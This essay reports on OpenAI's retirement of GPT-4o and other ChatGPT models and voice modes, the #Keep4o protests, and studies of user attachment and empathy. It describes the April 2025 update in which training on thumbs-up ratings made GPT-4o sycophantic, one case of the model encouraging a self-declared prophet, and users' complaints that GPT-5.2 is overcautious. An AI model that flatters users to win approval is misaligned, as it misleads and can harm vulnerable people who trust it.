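OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement and weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thought other changes, which had each looked good alone, might also have contributed.

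OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that people probably prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but hate flattery once it is everywhere. The Pro test of the merged experience could mislead OpenAI similarly. A tester might rate each answer as good and notice only after two weeks that ChatGPT has stopped being funny.

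OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a release and would announce even subtle changes to its models. In the parts of its November 2026 email that the press quoted, OpenAI described what the merged experience could do but did not say whether ChatGPT would sound different.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

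Within days, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said paying users could keep it while OpenAI watched how many did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the post in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

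Users who got GPT-4o back were still sometimes answered by a different model. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this as part of the same dispute. OpenAI wanted a model that handled distress better to answer those messages, but the voice could then change just when someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort was upset.

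OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now had better personalities and more settings for warmth and style. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

That percentage probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because free users could not. If OpenAI counted everyone and one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice, which is still a small share but perhaps too large to dismiss.

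The second protest was larger, at least on X, where Wu found that posts under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement. Some users tried to build their own copies with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered to developers. OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In August, it had removed the model without warning, before the sliders for warmth and enthusiasm existed. By February, it could argue that it had given notice, that few people still used the model, and that a replacement was available, though many protesters thought the replacement was poor.

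### Complaints about the models that followed

A month later OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, and users on its forum complained that they had received only nine days' notice. In the thread *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, they described GPT-5.2 as flat, overcautious and forgetful.

A novelist there gave the most useful evidence. In a scene from their book, adults secretly steer prey towards children on their first hunt, then joke that the gods helped. GPT-5.1 correctly identified the "gods" as the adults. GPT-5.2 missed the joke in all four attempts, and the reply the novelist posted discussed whether the gods were kind or wanted repayment. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because GPT-5.1 answered in an older conversation and GPT-5.2 in a new one, so GPT-5.1 may have had more context about the book. But if the novelist was right, some of what people miss as "personality" is the model's ability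 to infer what they mean, which a warmth slider won't restore.

Other users in the thread had tried to recreate the old voice. One reported spending four weeks on detailed instructions and dozens of sample replies. Another put real GPT-5.1 answers into the instructions of a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose) and found that GPT-5.2 either copied the sentences almost word for word or ignored them. This is discouraging for Mags, who might try the same with her favourite old replies, though a newer model may do better.

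OpenAI went ahead anyway, but it moved the affected conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 rather than to GPT-5.2, the model people were complaining about. It said GPT-5.3 Instant reflected users' feedback on tone. One person in the thread was hopeful about the new Instant model but called it "back on sedatives" after testing it.

OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing the model's name. It launched the model on 5 May, promising "a more natural conversational tone" (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026), and changed it twice by the end of June. The forum user who left after the first change also complained that most feedback posts of that kind were being locked. 9to5Mac reported that the second change was meant to make the model better at understanding the intent behind a question, as well as more fun. That change may have been a response to complaints or simply the next update.

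### Two attempts to retire a voice

ChatGPT's voice modes differ in manner as well as sound. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) explains that Standard voice responds with a delay because it passes speech through three models in turn, from one that recognises the words to one that reads out the reply. Advanced voice processes the sound directly but waits for the person to finish. GPT-Live listens and talks at the same time, and makes short remarks while the person is speaking.

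OpenAI had planned to switch off Standard on 9 September 2025 but dropped the plan the next day after complaints. Turley acknowledged that the voice was special to many people and said the company wanted to get the change right.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire Standard voice, in November 2026, gave users 31 days' notice. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reported that voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release in July. OpenAI will keep Advanced running for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* called the people who objected a "small, but very vocal contingent".

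One of them, a business owner who runs a Reddit community of more than 1,100 members, started the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). It asks OpenAI to keep Standard alongside GPT-Live. It also asks supporters to write about work, accessibility and whether they would cancel, and not to centre their messages on ChatGPT being their partner or only companion, because OpenAI has raised concerns about emotional reliance.

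This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it makes the campaign's messages poor evidence of why people want the voice, because someone who loves talking to it in the evenings now has a reason to write about productivity instead.

### Why the merger is harder to reverse

Most of these protesters could name what they wanted back, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 or Standard voice. The user in TechRadar's headline about the merger had lost "every bit of personality", but bringing back an old model might not restore it. GPT-6 Sol would not help if the merged experience gave it instructions written for Work, and neither would restoring the Chat tab if GPT-6.2 was the cause.

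The closest precedents are therefore the disputes in which a model kept its name but began to behave differently. Wu argues that a large enough change in a model's behaviour changes the service people receive, even if the name stays the same. That applies to the April 2025 update and the September 2025 model switching, and it could apply to the merged experience too. The automatic routing that worried the novelist on the Plus plan also resembles the September case.

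In April 2025, OpenAI cut much of ChatGPT's flattery in one night by changing the system instructions, before it restored the old model. If instructions from Work have made ChatGPT sound businesslike, a similar change could probably improve it within days.

Users also can't show their preference as clearly this time. While GPT-4o was available, OpenAI could count how many people chose it, and it used that figure to justify retiring the model. Users can't switch back to the old Chat, so OpenAI has no such figure for the merger.

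### What researchers learned from #Keep4o

To study the first protest, Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English posts published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or unique character, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Many posts fitted none of the study's categories. Among those that fitted at least one, about two-thirds expressed attachment.

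Lai also looked at how people described losing the choice of model. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also talked about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Posts with those words were no more likely to express grief. The sample is very small, and it can't show that feeling forced caused anyone to protest, but the result fits earlier research Lai cites, in which people adapted better to changes they could opt into. The November backlash might have been milder if OpenAI had let testers switch back.

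Wu collected many more posts, 61,846 from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together, the reason closest to "personality I worked hard to craft". If the merger's critics resemble the #Keep4o protesters, more of them will miss the way ChatGPT talked than the effort they put into personalising it.

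These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking the results. In a sample of 200 posts, one person and the majority vote of five AI models agreed only moderately on which posts gave personalised support as a reason. Their agreement score was 0.52, the lowest for the six main reasons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

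Wu also found that among posts with a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested a common complaint of the #Keep4o protesters. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, including one about grief and one with a teenager looking for an AI friend, and sent the same user messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran each conversation five times on each model, producing 2,100 replies. An automated system scored each reply from 1 to 10.

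GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. The clearest differences were in safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The gap in crisis recognition was much wider in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

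The study doesn't show that users imagined the change. All three models were told to "be warm, helpful, and honest", which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and most paying protesters would have been comparing GPT-4o with a larger one. Scoring replies on whether they validate feelings also misses much of what makes a voice familiar. For example, Mags's old ChatGPT would probably score low for accusing her of avoiding the lemons.

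The study does show that people can correctly notice that a model has changed but misidentify how. A user who says ChatGPT has gone cold may be reacting to longer answers, more advice or a different rhythm. This is a good reason for OpenAI to collect examples as well as descriptions from people who say they have lost a personality.

### What does a company owe people who liked the old voice?

The first argument for preserving a personality is that people have put work into it. One #Keep4o protester used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. A user in the GPT-5.1 thread compared that retirement to a design company deleting its logo tool and telling customers to make posters. OpenAI encourages this work by offering memory, projects and custom instructions, and it benefits when people stay because of what they have built.

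OpenAI has argued that no single voice can keep everyone happy, so it gives people settings. It made this point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after the flattering update, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The reply from the GPT-5.1 thread is that settings can't turn one model into another. Both points seem partly right. They suggest that people who have built something on a model deserve help moving it to another, but not that they can expect the model to stay forever.

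Notice is part of that help, and it is easy to give. Altman had promised plenty of it, but 15 days is hardly plenty for someone in the middle of a novel. OpenAI has since done better, giving users 30 days' notice in May 2026 before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 before retiring o3, according to its release notes. But long notice is a bad idea when the old behaviour is doing harm, as it was with the version of GPT-4o that encouraged a self-declared prophet.

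People who need Standard voice for accessibility are a smaller group with a stronger claim to keeping it. The petition for Standard voice argues that some people need predictable pacing and clear turns. A mode that talks while they are talking could be much harder for them to use. OpenAI says nearly all voice users have moved to GPT-Live, but that doesn't answer the argument, since accessibility mostly concerns people outside the majority. But the petition gives no figures for how many people need Standard, and OpenAI could meet the need by making GPT-Live wait until the user finishes speaking.

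Opponents of preservation worry most about dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used it heavily. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to depend on it more. The experiment didn't assign levels of trust, so dependence may have led to trust rather than the reverse.

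Other evidence is less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people assigned a companion by researchers may not become attached in the same way as people who seek one out.

Even if dependence is common, it doesn't justify taking a voice away abruptly. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some GPT-4o users were losing a support system and could grieve as they would for a friend. In the GPT-5.1 thread, a user who relied on the model to process trauma begged OpenAI to keep it. If OpenAI believes such people are vulnerable, it has more reason to manage the change carefully. The counterargument is that the same people are most at risk if they stay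 with a model that misses a crisis. Keeman and Keeman's result for the self-harming child is the best argument for retiring GPT-4o, much better than the fact that few people used it.

Sycophancy complicates these disputes because people may be defending a trait that is bad for them. Defenders can reply that they want warmth, jokes or understanding, and would happily give up the flattery. The novelist in the GPT-5.1 thread, for example, said its flattery was excessive but wanted the model anyway because it read their work so well. But OpenAI can't offer GPT-4o again with its humour and without its agreeableness unless it retrains the model, which might then no longer sound like GPT-4o.

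Old models also need support, testing and safety monitoring, and they take up computing power that newer models could use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. Users can answer that OpenAI already maintains old models for some customers. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and Enterprise and Edu customers can turn on some older models for a limited time. OpenAI could sell individuals a similar extension, but it would have to end eventually because each new generation adds more models to maintain.

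The merger weakens the argument about cost. If ChatGPT sounds different because of GPT-6.2, people who want the old voice are again asking OpenAI to keep an old model running. If it sounds different because of instructions written for an agent, they are only asking OpenAI to keep using the instructions it had already written for Chat. OpenAI would need to do some testing whenever the model changed, but that would be far less work than maintaining GPT-4o, and it wouldn't bring back an old model's safety problems.
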